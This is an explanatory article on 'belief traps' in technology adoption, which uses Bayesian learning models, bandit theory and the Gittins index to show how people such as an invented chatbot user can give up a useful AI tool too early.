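# Belief traps in technology adoption

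## What is a belief trap?

A belief trap occurs when a person underrates a tool, so does not use it, and so gets no evidence that would correct the belief. The idea belongs to the economics of technology adoption, the study of why people and firms take up new tools at different speeds or not at all. It can apply to any tool whose value people learn mainly by using it, such as a new seed, a medicine or a piece of software. *Learning to Adopt Generative AI* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2024) brought the term into the economics of AI with a study of early users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. How common such traps are matters for policy because a free trial or a short course might end a trap for good but would do little for someone who has sound reasons not to use the tool.

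Rosa, an invented case, runs the front office of a dental practice. Colleagues praise chatbots, so she tries one. She asks for a letter to patients who miss appointments and gets something too stiff to send. She asks about an insurance rule and gets the wrong deadline, which she discovers only after checking elsewhere. Rosa goes back to her search engine and never opens the chatbot again. Suppose that, over a year, it would have saved her time on most jobs of this sort. Her low opinion is then a mistake, and a loop of four steps keeps it in place:

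1. Rosa believes that the chatbot is worth less to her than the search engine.
2. Because she believes this, she does not use the chatbot.
3. Because she does not use it, she sees none of its answers, good or bad.
4. With nothing new to go on, she keeps her belief, and the next question that comes up goes to the search engine too.

This can happen even if Rosa is neither stubborn nor careless. She judged the chatbot by the two answers she had, and both were poor.

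### How one use changes a belief

Economists who model this kind of learning represent a belief as a best guess and a degree of uncertainty. Rosa's prior belief is what she expects before trying the chatbot. Its mean, m, is her best guess of the value of one use, and its variance, τ², measures how unsure she is. The true value, v, is the average benefit she would actually get per use. The alternative is what she uses instead, here the search engine, and its value per use is c. She knows c well after years of searching, an assumption that Ma and colleagues also make about their users.

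Each use of the chatbot gives Rosa a signal, a noisy piece of evidence about v. Signals average out to v in the long run, but any one of them can lie far from it, and their variance, σ², measures how far they scatter. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives her updated belief after a signal s:

updated mean = m + w × (s − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

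The weight w is Rosa's learning speed, the share of the gap between her old belief and the signal that she closes in one step. It falls as the signal variance σ² rises relative to the prior variance τ², so people learn slowly when a tool's results are erratic or when they were already fairly sure of their belief. With a prior mean of 0.5, a prior variance of 1 and a signal variance of 4, the weight is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, so one use moves Rosa's belief a fifth of the way to the signal.

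Suppose the search engine is worth 0.35 to her per use and the chatbot is actually worth 0.8. Her prior mean for the chatbot is 0.5, which is above 0.35, so she tries it. The stiff letter is worth nothing to her, a signal of 0, and her belief drops to 0.4. That is still above 0.35, so she asks again. The wrong deadline wastes her time, a signal of −0.2. She is now slightly surer of her belief (its variance has fallen from 1 to 0.8), so she gives this signal a weight of one sixth, down from one fifth, and her belief drops to 0.3. That is below 0.35, so she stops using the chatbot.

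Bad luck like Rosa's is common. If signals follow a normal distribution, about one use in three gives a signal of zero or less even though the tool is worth 0.8, and roughly one newcomer in eight begins with two such signals in a row. A third use with a typical signal of 0.8 would have raised Rosa's belief to about 0.37, just enough to make the chatbot look like the better choice again. Had she used it ten more times, with signals averaging 0.8, her belief would have reached about 0.61. But she stops using it, because at 0.3 the chatbot looks like a waste of a minute.

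A person is in a belief trap when their belief is below c but the true value is above it. After the stiff letter, Rosa rated the chatbot at 0.4 when its true value was 0.8, but she was not trapped because she was still using it and could still learn. If the true value had been 0.32, her belief of 0.3 would have been slightly too low but harmless, because the search engine would have been the better tool.

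A person is fully trapped only if using the tool is their sole source of evidence about it, and it seldom is. A colleague may show Rosa a good result, or she may read about the chatbot. Ma and colleagues allow for this by treating each ChatGPT news story a user opens as a further signal, though people in their sample opened only about one per hundred days. Outside evidence can free someone from the trap, but a person who has lost interest in a tool has little reason to look for such evidence.

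### Four situations that look like a trap

Rosa's browsing log shows that she tried a chatbot and does not use it. Other people's logs show the same pattern for different reasons.

People may also not use a technology for reasons other than a belief trap. A colleague who spends the day on the telephone may have given the chatbot a long, fair trial and correctly concluded that it is worth less to her than what she already does, which is informed rejection. Another would gladly use it but cannot pay for it. A third thinks well of the chatbot but keeps using a search engine out of habit, because her browser opens to it, or doesn't switch because moving her templates would take an afternoon. A fourth refuses on principle, perhaps because she objects to how companies gather training text, and would refuse however good the answers were.

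Asking people for their reasons does not distinguish these cases. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 51% never use chatbots. Of these non-users, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% concern about their personal information, 45% distrust of the answers' accuracy and 29% not knowing how to use a chatbot. Distrust of accuracy might be a mistake, like Rosa's, or sound judgement, like that of her colleague who works by telephone, and the same is true of lack of interest. The survey listed five possible reasons, which did not include price or habit. Two thirds of non-users thought it unlikely that they would use a chatbot in the next twelve months, but people would give that answer whether they were in a trap or had judged correctly.

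More telling is what happens if someone makes the person use the tool again, often enough to produce many signals, and then lets go.

| Why the person does not use the tool | Belief about the tool during the forced trial | Use after the trial ends |
|---|---|---|
| Belief trap | Rises towards the true value | Continues |
| Informed rejection | Stays about where it was | Stops |
| Inability to pay | Stays high | Stops when the price returns |
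| Habit or switching cost | Need not change | Often continues, since the effort of changing over is past |
| Refusal on principle | May rise, but the objection remains | Stops |

The trial has to be long. After two uses Rosa's learning speed is down to a seventh, and one more poor answer would make her more pessimistic. A researcher who stopped there would mistake her for an informed rejecter. Some beliefs also can't be corrected by any trial. Drafting letters teaches Rosa nothing about what the company does with her patients' details, so a mistaken fear about that would remain however many she drafted.

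People may keep using a tool after trying it because the trial corrected their beliefs or because they formed a habit, so researchers have to measure what people think of the tool as well as what they do. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that did this with Google users and found the pattern a belief trap predicts. Requiring people to choose a search engine, which removes most of the effort of switching, raised the market share of Microsoft's Bing by only 1.1 percentage points, according to Search Engine Journal, a trade publication. People who were paid to try Bing came to think better of it, and many preferred to stay. The same trade report says Bing's perceived quality rose by 0.6 standard deviations after use, about a third of the gap that users had seen between the two engines.

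Other forces also affected which search engine people used. Many people whose default engine the researchers had changed to Bing never changed it back, which Allcott and colleagues interpret as a sign of inattention. In their summary for ProMarket, an online publication on competition policy, they write that Google does offer higher quality, but that users overestimate the difference. Market shares alone could not have shown how much of Google's lead came from quality, how much from mistaken beliefs and how much from inattention.

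### Where the term comes from

The phrase "belief trap" was first applied to social customs. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, sought to explain why families in parts of Africa kept up infibulation, the harshest form of female genital mutilation, and why Chinese families had bound their daughters' feet for a thousand years. Mackie used the phrase for beliefs that people cannot revise because "the believed costs of testing the belief are too high". The Bambara of Mali, for instance, believed that contact with the clitoris during intercourse would kill a man, and some groups in Nigeria believed that a baby would die if its head touched the clitoris at birth. Nobody who holds such a belief will test it. People also had no uncut women to compare with, because every girl underwent the operation before puberty, and its harms often appeared long afterwards.

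News from outside could weaken this kind of trap. Chinese reformers told people that the rest of the world did not bind women's feet, and Mackie counts this as the way out of the belief trap. The news was not enough to end the practice, because a family that stopped alone would spoil its daughter's chances of marriage. So the reformers also founded associations of parents who pledged neither to bind their daughters' feet nor to let their sons marry women with bound feet. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share of women with bound feet fell from 94% in 1899 to zero in 1919. Rosa faces no such social constraint, because she can go back to the chatbot without anyone else's consent.

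Scheffer, Borsboom and colleagues (2022), in *Belief traps*, used the term "belief trap" for beliefs that persist despite counterevidence, such as prejudices, conspiracy theories and the delusions of psychiatric patients. In their model, a belief grows stronger with the evidence a person perceives for it, and the belief in turn biases what the person perceives, which is confirmation bias. If the person also tends to think in black and white, the same objective evidence can sustain either firm belief or firm disbelief. Evidence that a neutral observer would call evenly balanced then strengthens whichever view the person already has, and the person abandons that view only when the contrary evidence becomes very strong. In one of their examples, readers who favoured organic food did not change their opinion after seeing a large review that found no significant nutritional advantage in it.

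Ma and colleagues present the belief trap as a new concept. The term was already 28 years old, but they use it in a different sense. They compare their belief trap to the poverty trap, in which being poor keeps a person or a country poor. In their model, users revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using a version of the formula above that pools all of a day's uses and news stories. These users accept both good and bad answers as evidence. But someone who decides after a single trial that the tool is useless may stop using it, and so never see the answers that would change her mind.

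This separates Rosa from the believers Scheffer and colleagues describe, who see the evidence and discount it. She is more like Mackie's families, since neither she nor they run the test. The families avoid it because they fear a death, while Rosa skips it because she expects nothing from it, even though it would take only a minute.

Each kind of belief trap may need a different remedy. Mackie's families needed to see how others fared without running the risk themselves. For rigid beliefs, Scheffer and colleagues recommend sustained exposure to counterevidence and a deliberate effort to correct how one interprets it, as in cognitive behavioural therapy. For a belief trap in Ma and colleagues' sense, more uses should be enough, provided that people learn from them roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Real users may fall somewhat short of that. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI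 Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants revised their beliefs about an AI system in the right direction but only half as far as the rule requires. Updating this way would make someone like Rosa slower to give up on a chatbot and also slower to come back to it.

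## How can learning from one's own use lead a person to stop too soon?

Rosa gave up a useful chatbot after two poor answers. We can calculate how likely this was, and which kinds of people are most likely to do the same, by applying the formula for one use again after each further use.

### From one use to many

Suppose someone has used a tool n times, and call the sum of the n signals S. If the prior belief and the signals both follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives

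mean after n uses = (σ²m + τ²S) / (σ² + nτ²)

variance after n uses = σ²τ² / (σ² + nτ²)

The mean is a weighted average of what the person expected and what they have seen, in which the prior belief counts as much as σ²/τ² signals. For Rosa, σ² = 4 and τ² = 1, so her prior belief counts as much as four signals. The variance depends only on the number of uses, not their results, and shrinks with each use.

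A further rule has to turn the belief into a choice. The simplest is that of a myopic user, someone who picks whatever looks best now and puts no value on what a trial would teach. Such a person uses the tool while its expected value exceeds the alternative, that is, while the mean is above c. The first time the mean falls to c or below, they switch. No more signals come in after that, so the mean stays where it is and the switch is final. (A forward-looking user, who does count what a trial would teach, would hold on longer.)

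Some rearranging makes the rule easier to picture. The mean is above c exactly when

(s₁ − c) + (s₂ − c) + … + (sₙ − c) > −σ²(m − c)/τ²

The left side is the person's total gain or loss so far from using the tool instead of the alternative. The right side is a loss limit that stays the same however often they use the tool. So a myopic user who follows Bayes' rule quits once they are down by a set amount, as a gambler might. The limit is larger if the person expected the tool to be much better than the alternative (a large m − c), was sure of that expectation (a small τ²), or knows that results are erratic (a large σ²).

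Suppose Daniel values a chatbot by the minutes it saves him compared with his search engine, so c = 0. It saves him one minute per use on average (v = 1), but he expects half a minute (m = 0.5) with a variance of τ² = 1. The signals have a variance of σ² = 4, or a standard deviation of two minutes. His loss limit is therefore 4 × 0.5 / 1 = 2 minutes, so he stops after a single use if the signal is below −2, meaning that the chatbot took over two minutes longer than the search engine. A signal of −2 is one and a half standard deviations below the true average, so this happens about 6.7% of the time.

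Daniel may still stop later even if his first use goes well. His total after n uses averages n minutes, with a standard deviation of 2√n. After four uses the limit is still only one and a half standard deviations below the average, as it was after the first use. After 25 uses it is 2.7 standard deviations below, and he is unlikely to stop. More than half of the people in his position who ever stop do so within two uses.

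### The chance of ever stopping

Daniel's running total is a random walk with upward drift, because each use adds a random amount that averages v − c = 1. He stops if the total ever reaches −2, and a short argument gives an upper bound on the probability that this happens.

If D is the running total, the quantity exp(−2(v − c)D/σ²) starts at 1, because D starts at 0. For Daniel it is exp(−D/2), which grows when he loses time. With normal signals, its expected value after the next use always equals its present value, because the drift in D lowers it exactly as much as the scatter in D raises it. It therefore behaves like a player's stake in a fair game where the stake can never be negative. A player who starts such a game with 1 has at most a 1 in 2.7 chance of ever reaching 2.7, since otherwise the average stake would exceed 1. By the time Daniel's total has fallen to −2, the point at which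 he stops, the quantity has grown to at least exp(1), or about 2.7, so the chance that he ever stops is at most 37%.

The last step is Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales*, derive a large family of bounds from it. For a myopic user with normal beliefs and signals it gives

chance of ever stopping ≤ exp(−2(v − c)(m − c)/τ²)

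The bound does not depend on the signal variance. Noisier signals make each step of the walk larger, but they also raise the loss limit, and the two effects cancel.

Daniel's real chance of stopping is lower than 37%. That bound would be exact for Brownian motion, which moves continuously, but Daniel's total moves in jumps, so it usually lands some way past the limit when it crosses. *Complete corrected diffusion approximations for the maximum of a random walk* (Blanchet and Glynn, 2006) gives the exact formula, which multiplies the bound by a factor below one to account for this overshoot. When the drift is small and the steps are normally distributed, the overshoot averages about 0.58 standard deviations, a figure that *On Lerch's transcendent and the Gaussian random walk* (Janssen and van Leeuwaarden, 2007) expresses through the Riemann zeta function. Accounting for the overshoot lowers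 Daniel's chance of ever stopping to about 20%.

The overshoot also explains why noise matters even though it doesn't change the bound. In this table, only the signal variance differs from Daniel's numbers, and the bound is 37% in every row.

| Signal variance σ² | Learning speed at the first use | Chance of stopping after the first use | Chance of ever stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 1.2% | about 1.3% |
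| 4 | 20% | 6.7% | about 20% |
| 100 | 1% | under 0.0001% | about 33% |

In the last row, the loss limit is 50 minutes, or five standard deviations of a single signal, so each jump is small compared with the distance to the limit and the overshoot hardly matters. Almost nobody stops after one bad answer, but a third of users stop after a run of mediocre luck that lasts about fifty uses on average. A researcher who watched only the first week or so would wrongly conclude that the erratic tool keeps its users better than the moderately noisy one.

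The bound depends on the prior belief and on how good the tool is. If Daniel had expected a saving of only a quarter of a minute, it would rise from 37% to 61%. The same would happen if he kept his original expectation but held it more loosely, with τ² = 2. If he held that expectation more firmly, with τ² = 0.25, the bound would fall to 2%. Even if he had correctly expected the full minute, it would still be 14%. So the people most at risk are those who expect the tool to be only slightly better than what they have and are unsure even of that, as many newcomers to a new technology are.

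Fast learning can help or hurt, depending on its cause. People learn quickly when their signals have little noise (small σ²), and then few stop by mistake. They also learn quickly when they have little idea what to expect (large τ²), and then one bad signal can undo a good opinion. Ma and colleagues attribute differences in learning speed between people to differences in σ², so in their model slow learners get noisier signals and are at greater risk of stopping too soon.

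Rosa expected the chatbot to be only 0.15 better than her search engine, but it was 0.45 better. The bound on the chance that she would stop using it at some point is 87%, and the real chance is about two in three. Someone with her expectations would therefore probably give up a good tool.

A larger advantage makes a mistake less likely, because v − c appears in the exponent. If the chatbot saved Daniel three minutes per use instead of one, the bound would fall to 5%. So traps of this kind are most common when the tool is only a little better than the alternative, which is also when a person loses the least from each missed use.

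All this applies to people whose prior mean is above c. Those who start below it never try the tool, regardless of luck. Computer scientists study the same situation as a "multi-armed bandit", named after a row of slot machines with unknown odds, and call a myopic player greedy. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023), by Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, considers two uncertain options that succeed or fail at each use. If people's beliefs are right on average, and they expect the first option to succeed 10 percentage points more often than the second, there is at least a 10% chance that they never try the second. Under mild conditions on the beliefs, the second is sometimes the better one, and the loss then grows with every choice. Researchers had long believed that greedy choice generally performs poorly, but had shown it only in simple special cases. According to *Bandit Social Learning with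 Exploration Episodes* (2026), later work has established that greedy choice typically carries some chance of such a failure.

### When use becomes rare instead of stopping

Nobody applies a cut-off as strictly as Daniel. A person who rates a chatbot slightly below a search engine will still open it now and then, because the search engine is slow that day or the question happens to suit a conversation. Ma and colleagues allow for this with logit choice, a standard formula in economics for choices that depend partly on things the researcher cannot see. If b is the person's current mean belief about the tool, then on each occasion

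chance of using the tool = 1 / (1 + exp(c − b))

When the tool seems exactly as good as the alternative, the person uses it half the time. The formula measures value in units about the size of a typical passing influence, rather than in minutes, so a small gap hardly matters. If Rosa's values were in these units, her gap of 0.05 would leave her using the chatbot on 49% of occasions, and she would soon discover her mistake.

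When the gap is large, for example when the tool seems 5 units worse, the chance of use is about 0.7% per occasion. At 16 occasions a day, roughly the combined average for searches and ChatGPT visits in Ma and colleagues' sample, the person uses the tool about once every nine days. Each use gives a signal that moves the belief, so under this rule a belief trap can last a long time but is never permanent.

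How quickly a person recovers from too low an opinion of a tool depends on how much the next signal counts. Suppose the tool is 1 unit better than the alternative, the person thinks it is 5 units worse, and every signal and waiting time takes its average value. If the next use closes a tenth of the gap between belief and signal, the person comes to rate the tool as highly as the alternative in about a month. The first ten uses take 25 days, and the waits shorten as the belief improves. If the next use closes only a hundredth of the gap, the same recovery takes about ten months. A person who gave up early, after few signals, can therefore return fairly quickly, but one with a long record of bad luck or a tool whose results are very noisy cannot.

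Under logit choice, users never quit for good, so a researcher has to decide how rare use must be before it counts as a trap. Ma and colleagues count a simulated user as trapped if, after a year, the chance of using ChatGPT is below 1% of what it would be if the user knew its true value. If a tool is 1 unit better than the alternative, a user who knows this has a 73% chance of choosing it, so a user counts as trapped when the actual chance is below 0.73%. This happens when the user believes the tool is at least about 4.9 units worse than the alternative.

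Daniel's belief could hardly fall that low, because his prior has a standard deviation of 1 and his opinion rarely moves far from where it started. A belief can fall that low only if people start out with very little idea of what the tool is worth. Ma and colleagues assume that they do and fix the prior variance at about 55, a standard deviation of more than 7 units. The strict rule can therefore trap someone whose belief is only just below the alternative, while logit choice traps only people with a very low opinion of the tool.

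### Why the errors run one way

Suppose instead that Daniel's chatbot wastes a minute of his time per use on average (v = −1), and nothing else changes. He still expects it to save him half a minute, so he overrates it. He starts using it, his running total drifts downwards, and he is certain to reach his loss limit eventually, after three or four uses on average. His mistake corrects itself because it leads him to use the chatbot, which gives him evidence that it wastes his time.

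When the chatbot is good, about one in five people in Daniel's position end up permanently underrating it, because they get no more evidence once they stop using it. Among people who have had plenty of time to learn, a sizeable minority avoid a good tool, but hardly anyone still uses a bad one by mistake.

Organisation researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, nor on a cold one. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) showed that repeating what has worked and dropping what has not can lead people and organisations to avoid risk and resist change. This behaviour is commonly attributed to traits such as a dislike of uncertainty, but it can arise without them. People are most likely to drop risky options, because these are the most likely to look bad at the first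 try.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) briefly reviews later studies that tested the idea in several fields. Denrell considers the experimental support at the level of individuals good. Erev and Roth used the effect to explain patterns in how people take risks in the laboratory. Fetchenhauer and Dunning used it to explain why people think others less trustworthy than they are, since people find out whether a stranger deserves their trust only if they give it. Dittmar and Duchin used field data to show that it can account for differences in how much risk company executives take. None of these studies is about adopting a tool, but in each one a person's choice determines whether they see the evidence.

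Denrell also answers the objection that early versions of the theory assumed a bad experience leads to complete avoidance, which is rare. He considers a learner who samples something twice, then takes ten more samples if the average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The true average is zero. If the first two samples average +1, ten more pull the overall average down to about 0.17. If they average −1, one more leaves it at about −0.67, so a bad start has a more lasting effect than a good one. When the samples have a standard deviation of 1, the mean of many such learners' averages is −0.14 instead of zero, and 59% of learners end up below zero. With a standard deviation of 5, the mean error is five times as large. This is close to what happens under logit choice, where a low opinion makes use rarer without ending it. There, the error disappears in the long run as samples accumulate,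 whereas under complete avoidance it never does.

Denrell repeats the exercise with learners who follow Bayes' rule, and so account for how few samples they have instead of taking a plain average. Their beliefs are correct on average, but most learners still end up below the prior mean: 53% when the signal variance equals the prior variance, and 58% when it is five times as large. The high opinions balance the more numerous low ones because people with high opinions have taken many samples and hold extreme opinions with confidence, while those with low opinions have taken few and remain close to the prior. So most people in a population can be disappointed in something without any of them reasoning badly.

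A widespread low opinion of a new tool is weak evidence that the tool is poor, at least when most of the people who hold that opinion have used the tool only a few times. It is also weak evidence that these people are biased against new things.

### What keeps a low belief in place

A low belief about a tool reinforces itself when five conditions hold: the person learns about the tool only from their own use, the results of that use are noisy, the alternative is good, the person considers only the immediate payoff, and the tool does not change. Real cases meet these conditions to different degrees.

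The first condition matters most. If signals arrive whatever the person does, the choice no longer affects what they learn, as *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) points out for learning in general. Daniel's running total would keep updating after he stopped, and its upward drift would lead him to start again. If the outside signals were as clear as his own, two or three would be enough on average. News stories and colleagues' remarks are usually vaguer, so he would need more.

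Someone also has to do the experimenting that produces outside signals. In Banihashem and colleagues' model, customers arrive one after another and see the results of every customer before them. Each picks what looks best at that moment and leaves the experimenting to others. They can still all settle on the worse product, because after a poor start nobody buys the better one and its record stops growing. A small share of optimists, who judge each product as favorably as the evidence allows, largely fixes this. They keep trying the better product until its record is long enough to convince everyone else. Two or three enthusiasts in an office could do the same for a chatbot by showing their results to colleagues, provided that the colleagues do similar work.

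A better alternative shrinks both the new tool's true advantage and the advantage people expect it to have. If Daniel's search engine were one minute worse per use, the bound on his chance of ever stopping would fall from 37% to 0.25%. If it were 0.4 minutes better, the bound would rise to 89%, although the chatbot would still be the better tool. People with poor alternatives keep using a new tool through its bad days and so learn how useful it is. A decline in the alternative can also end a trap that has already formed. When Daniel stops, he usually believes the chatbot is only a tenth or two of a minute worse per use than his search engine, so he would go back to the chatbot if the search engine became slightly worse.

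When signals are clearer, people who try the tool rarely misjudge it. In the table above, only 1.3% of them stop by mistake when the signal variance is 0.25. Clearer signals don't help someone whose expectations are too low to try the tool even once, and under the strict rule that person stays away however reliable the tool has become.

A forward-looking user keeps trying a tool for longer than a myopic one, accepting some expected loss now for the chance of learning that the tool is worth keeping. Under logit choice, even a myopic user experiments a little by accident, because passing influences sometimes lead them to use the tool when their belief alone would rule it out.

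The last condition, that the tool stays the same, is the least realistic for software. Suppose a chatbot really was a minute worse than Daniel's search engine when he tried it, so he was right to give it up. A year later, a new version is a minute better than the search engine. Because he no longer uses the chatbot, he doesn't find out, and his once-correct belief has become a belief trap. If a tool he uses every day gets worse, however, he notices within days.

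A person who knows that the tool may have changed should become less sure of an old opinion over time, so that a new signal would change it more. Under the strict rule this does not help, because a myopic user decides whether to try again based only on the mean of the belief, which growing doubt does not change. Under logit choice it does help, because each of the rare uses then moves the belief further. The formulas at the start of this section omit this growing doubt, and their variance only falls, as if evidence from an early version were as good as evidence from the latest. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that models of this kind do not directly handle product upgrades, and they check their results by re-estimating the model on the months before OpenAI released GPT-4, a major upgrade, in March 2023.

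## Would a user who looks ahead still stop too soon?

Daniel, a myopic user, gives up a good chatbot about one time in five. Looking ahead makes this mistake much rarer, but some people who plan perfectly will still give up a good tool.

### What a trial is worth

Daniel's repeated choice is a bandit problem. The biostatistician William Thompson posed an early version in 1933, with medical treatments in mind. According to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019), the name "two-armed bandit" first appeared in 1956. The mathematician Peter Whittle recalled that the problem so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage.

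In a simple case, a tool is worth either +10 or −1 per use, the alternative is worth 0, and a single trial reveals which kind of tool it is. The user believes the tool is good with probability p. A myopic user expects a trial to be worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, and so tries the tool if p is at least 1/11.

A forward-looking user notices that the two outcomes last for different lengths of time. If the tool is bad, she loses 1 and never touches it again. If it is good, she gains 10 now and 10 on every later use. Suppose she discounts each use by a factor of 0.9 relative to the one before. The later uses of a good tool are then worth 10 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 90 to her today, and the trial as a whole is worth

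11p − 1 + 90p = 101p − 1

She tries the tool if p is at least 1/101. The extra term, 90p, is the value of information, which is what she expects to gain later because the trial lets her choose better. If she thinks the tool has a 5% chance of being good, she expects to lose 0.45 on the trial itself, but the information is worth 4.5.

The threshold depends heavily on the discount factor. It is 1/21 at a factor of 0.5 and 1/1001 at 0.99. The factor covers impatience and the chance that the user will soon have no need for the tool. It applies per use, so it should be close to 1 for anything people do all day. Someone who chooses between a search engine and a chatbot 16 times a day, and expects the choice to matter for a year, has nearly 6,000 uses ahead of her. A farmer who picks a seed once a year has far fewer, and could sensibly apply a factor of 0.9.

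### The Gittins index

When results are noisy, one trial is rarely enough to judge a tool, so a forward-looking user has to consider every sequence of good and bad results that might follow, for every option she has. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins found a way to score each option separately. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain this score as a comparison of each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. If a user could switch at any time to a fixed payoff per use and keep it for good, a tool's Gittins index is the payoff at which she would be indifferent between switching now and trying the tool first. The best plan is to always choose the option with the highest index.

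Yao (2006), in *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process*, gives the defining formula. With δ for the discount factor, s₁, s₂ and so on for the payoffs of successive uses, and N for the use after which the person stops,

index = the highest attainable value of E[s₁ + δs₂ + … + δᴺ⁻¹s_N] / E[1 + δ + … + δᴺ⁻¹]

Here E means the average over everything the person thinks possible. "Highest attainable" means that she uses the best rule for stopping, which may depend on the results so far. The index is therefore the best average payoff per use she can expect from the tool, given that she is free to quit. In the simple case above, the best rule is to stop after one use if the tool is bad and never to stop if it is good, which gives an index of (101p − 1) / (1 + 9p). At p = 1/11, a myopic user expects a payoff of zero from the tool, but the index is 4.5, so a forward-looking user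 would give up a sure 4 per use to try it.

Looking one step ahead isn't enough. In an example from Scully and Terenin, a person has a sure prize of 10 and can pay 1 to open either of two boxes before keeping one prize. The first box holds 14 with probability one half and otherwise nothing; the second holds 18 with probability one fifth and otherwise nothing. If she could open only one, the first would be better, with an expected gain of 1 against 0.6. But she may open both, and starting with the second nets 11.4 on average, against 11.3 if she starts with the first. The indices, 12 for the first box and 13 for the second, give the right order. The second box should come first because she can still try the first if it is empty, and can stop without paying again if it holds 18.

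When beliefs and signals are normally distributed, a tool's index equals the mean belief plus a bonus for what the user can still learn. Yao shows that greater uncertainty in the belief never lowers the bonus and noisier signals never raise it. Daniel's prior belief counted as much as four signals, so after six uses his belief rests on the equivalent of ten. His bonus is then about 0.26 minutes with a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.71 minutes with 0.99, based on values that Gittins computed and Yao reprints. A patient Daniel, with the higher discount factor, would therefore keep using the chatbot at that point unless he expected to lose more than about 0.71 minutes per use.

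His loss limit now grows with use instead of staying at 2 minutes. With a factor of 0.99, the limit is about 9 minutes after six uses and 12 minutes after 46, and his chance of ever giving up the chatbot drops from about 20% to under 2%. With a factor of 0.9, that chance is between 4% and 11%.

The index gives the best plan only if the person discounts by a constant factor per choice, uses one option at a time, and believes that the options are independent, so that she learns nothing about one from the results of another. An option must also not change while she isn't using it.

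### Why the best plan can still end on the worse option

Patience raises Daniel's loss limit but does not remove it. An upper bound in Yao's paper implies that with a discount factor of 0.99, the limit never exceeds about 16 minutes. Bad luck can put him 16 minutes behind even with a good tool. At that point, the time he expects to lose on another trial exceeds the discounted benefit he expects from it, so he stops. Like a myopic user, he then never returns, because the chatbot's index no longer changes.

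Even someone who experiments optimally can settle on the worse option for good, as the economist Michael Rothschild showed in a 1974 paper. His example is a shop that does not know how many customers will buy at each of two prices, and it may end up charging the less profitable one forever. Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, state that this can happen when the options are independent and the discount factor stays fixed below 1. Noise also matters, because if one trial revealed everything, nobody who tried a good tool would drop it.

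*Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) extended Rothschild's result to a much wider class of payoffs. Jacko stresses that the result depends on discounting. A person who cared only about the average payoff over an endless future could test every option again and again without lowering that average, and would eventually find the best one.

In 1984, Andrew McLennan showed another way the same outcome can arise. His seller can charge any price and knows that demand follows one of two curves. At the price where the curves cross, expected sales are the same under both, so selling at that price doesn't help the seller tell which curve is true. A seller whose best guess leads to that price can stay there for good without finding out. Unlike Daniel, who stops learning because he leaves the tool, McLennan's seller keeps selling.

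Easley and Kiefer (1988) studied such problems in general in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*. A person's beliefs settle down in the long run, though not always on the truth, and the best plan leads to complete learning in some problems but not in others. When a person can vary how much she uses something, the shape of the payoff also matters. Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991), in *Optimal Learning by Experimentation*, conclude that local properties such as smoothness are crucial to whether she finds the true best choice. If the payoff is smooth, a small change in dose or price can reveal which way to move. Someone who can only choose whether to open a chatbot can't make such a small change.

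A person who never finds out which tool is better loses very little, measured from the moment of choice. *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data* (Easley and Kiefer, 1989) shows that some plan always discovers the truth, as far as the data can reveal it, and has a payoff as close as we like to the best possible. Daniel could, for instance, stop using the chatbot but try it again after 500 uses of his search engine, then after 5,000 more, and so on forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, a minute gained or lost 500 uses from now counts for less than half a second today. He therefore sees little difference between this plan and one without retrials, even though never retrying may leave him with the wrong tool for life.

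For the same reason, patient people lose less. Fudenberg and He prove that as the discount factor approaches 1, the average loss per use from not knowing the truth shrinks to zero, whatever the truth is. Their proof covers options that share some evidence, but it requires a prior belief that gives every possibility some probability, spread fairly evenly.

They also give an example where patience does not help. A person is 90% sure that the old tool always pays one half and the new one always pays nothing, and she spreads the other 10% over every other possibility. In fact, the old tool always pays one half and the new one always pays 1. Each time the old tool pays one half, she grows more confident in both parts of her belief. She would try the new tool only after the old one surprised her, since waiting lets her keep the old tool's payoff. The old tool never surprises her, so she never tries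 the new one, however patient she is. The example depends on her believing that the two tools' payoffs are linked. If she thought them independent, she would learn nothing about the new tool from the old one's results and would have no reason to wait.

### Reasonable stops and mistaken ones

A person can therefore be right to stop using a tool, given what she knew, even if it would have served her better than what she uses instead. Her decision was reasonable if another trial wasn't worthwhile based on what she knew at the time. Whether she is in a belief trap depends on whether she would actually have been better off with the tool. The trap rate is the share of simulated users who have almost stopped using a tool that they would gain from, so a high rate means that people are missing out, but not necessarily that they decided badly.

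The two standards support different claims about welfare. Suppose each of 1,000 people correctly believes that a tool has a 1 in 200 chance of being worth +10 to them per use, and is otherwise worth −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, none of them tries it. Five of them would have gained 100 each over time, so they are missing out on a good tool. But a government that made everyone try it would do harm overall, because the five would gain 500 in total and the other 995 would lose 995. It could help only by finding a less harmful way to identify the five, such as a good description of the jobs the tool does well.

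Now suppose the correct odds are 1 in 20 and the users are myopic. Again nobody tries the tool, since 1/20 is below 1/11. In a compulsory trial, 50 users would gain 5,000 in total and the other 950 would lose 1 each, for a net gain of 4,050. If the users care about the later uses at all, they chose badly by their own standards. The case for pushing people to try a tool therefore needs evidence about how they weigh the future and whether their expectations are accurate, as well as evidence that some of them would benefit.

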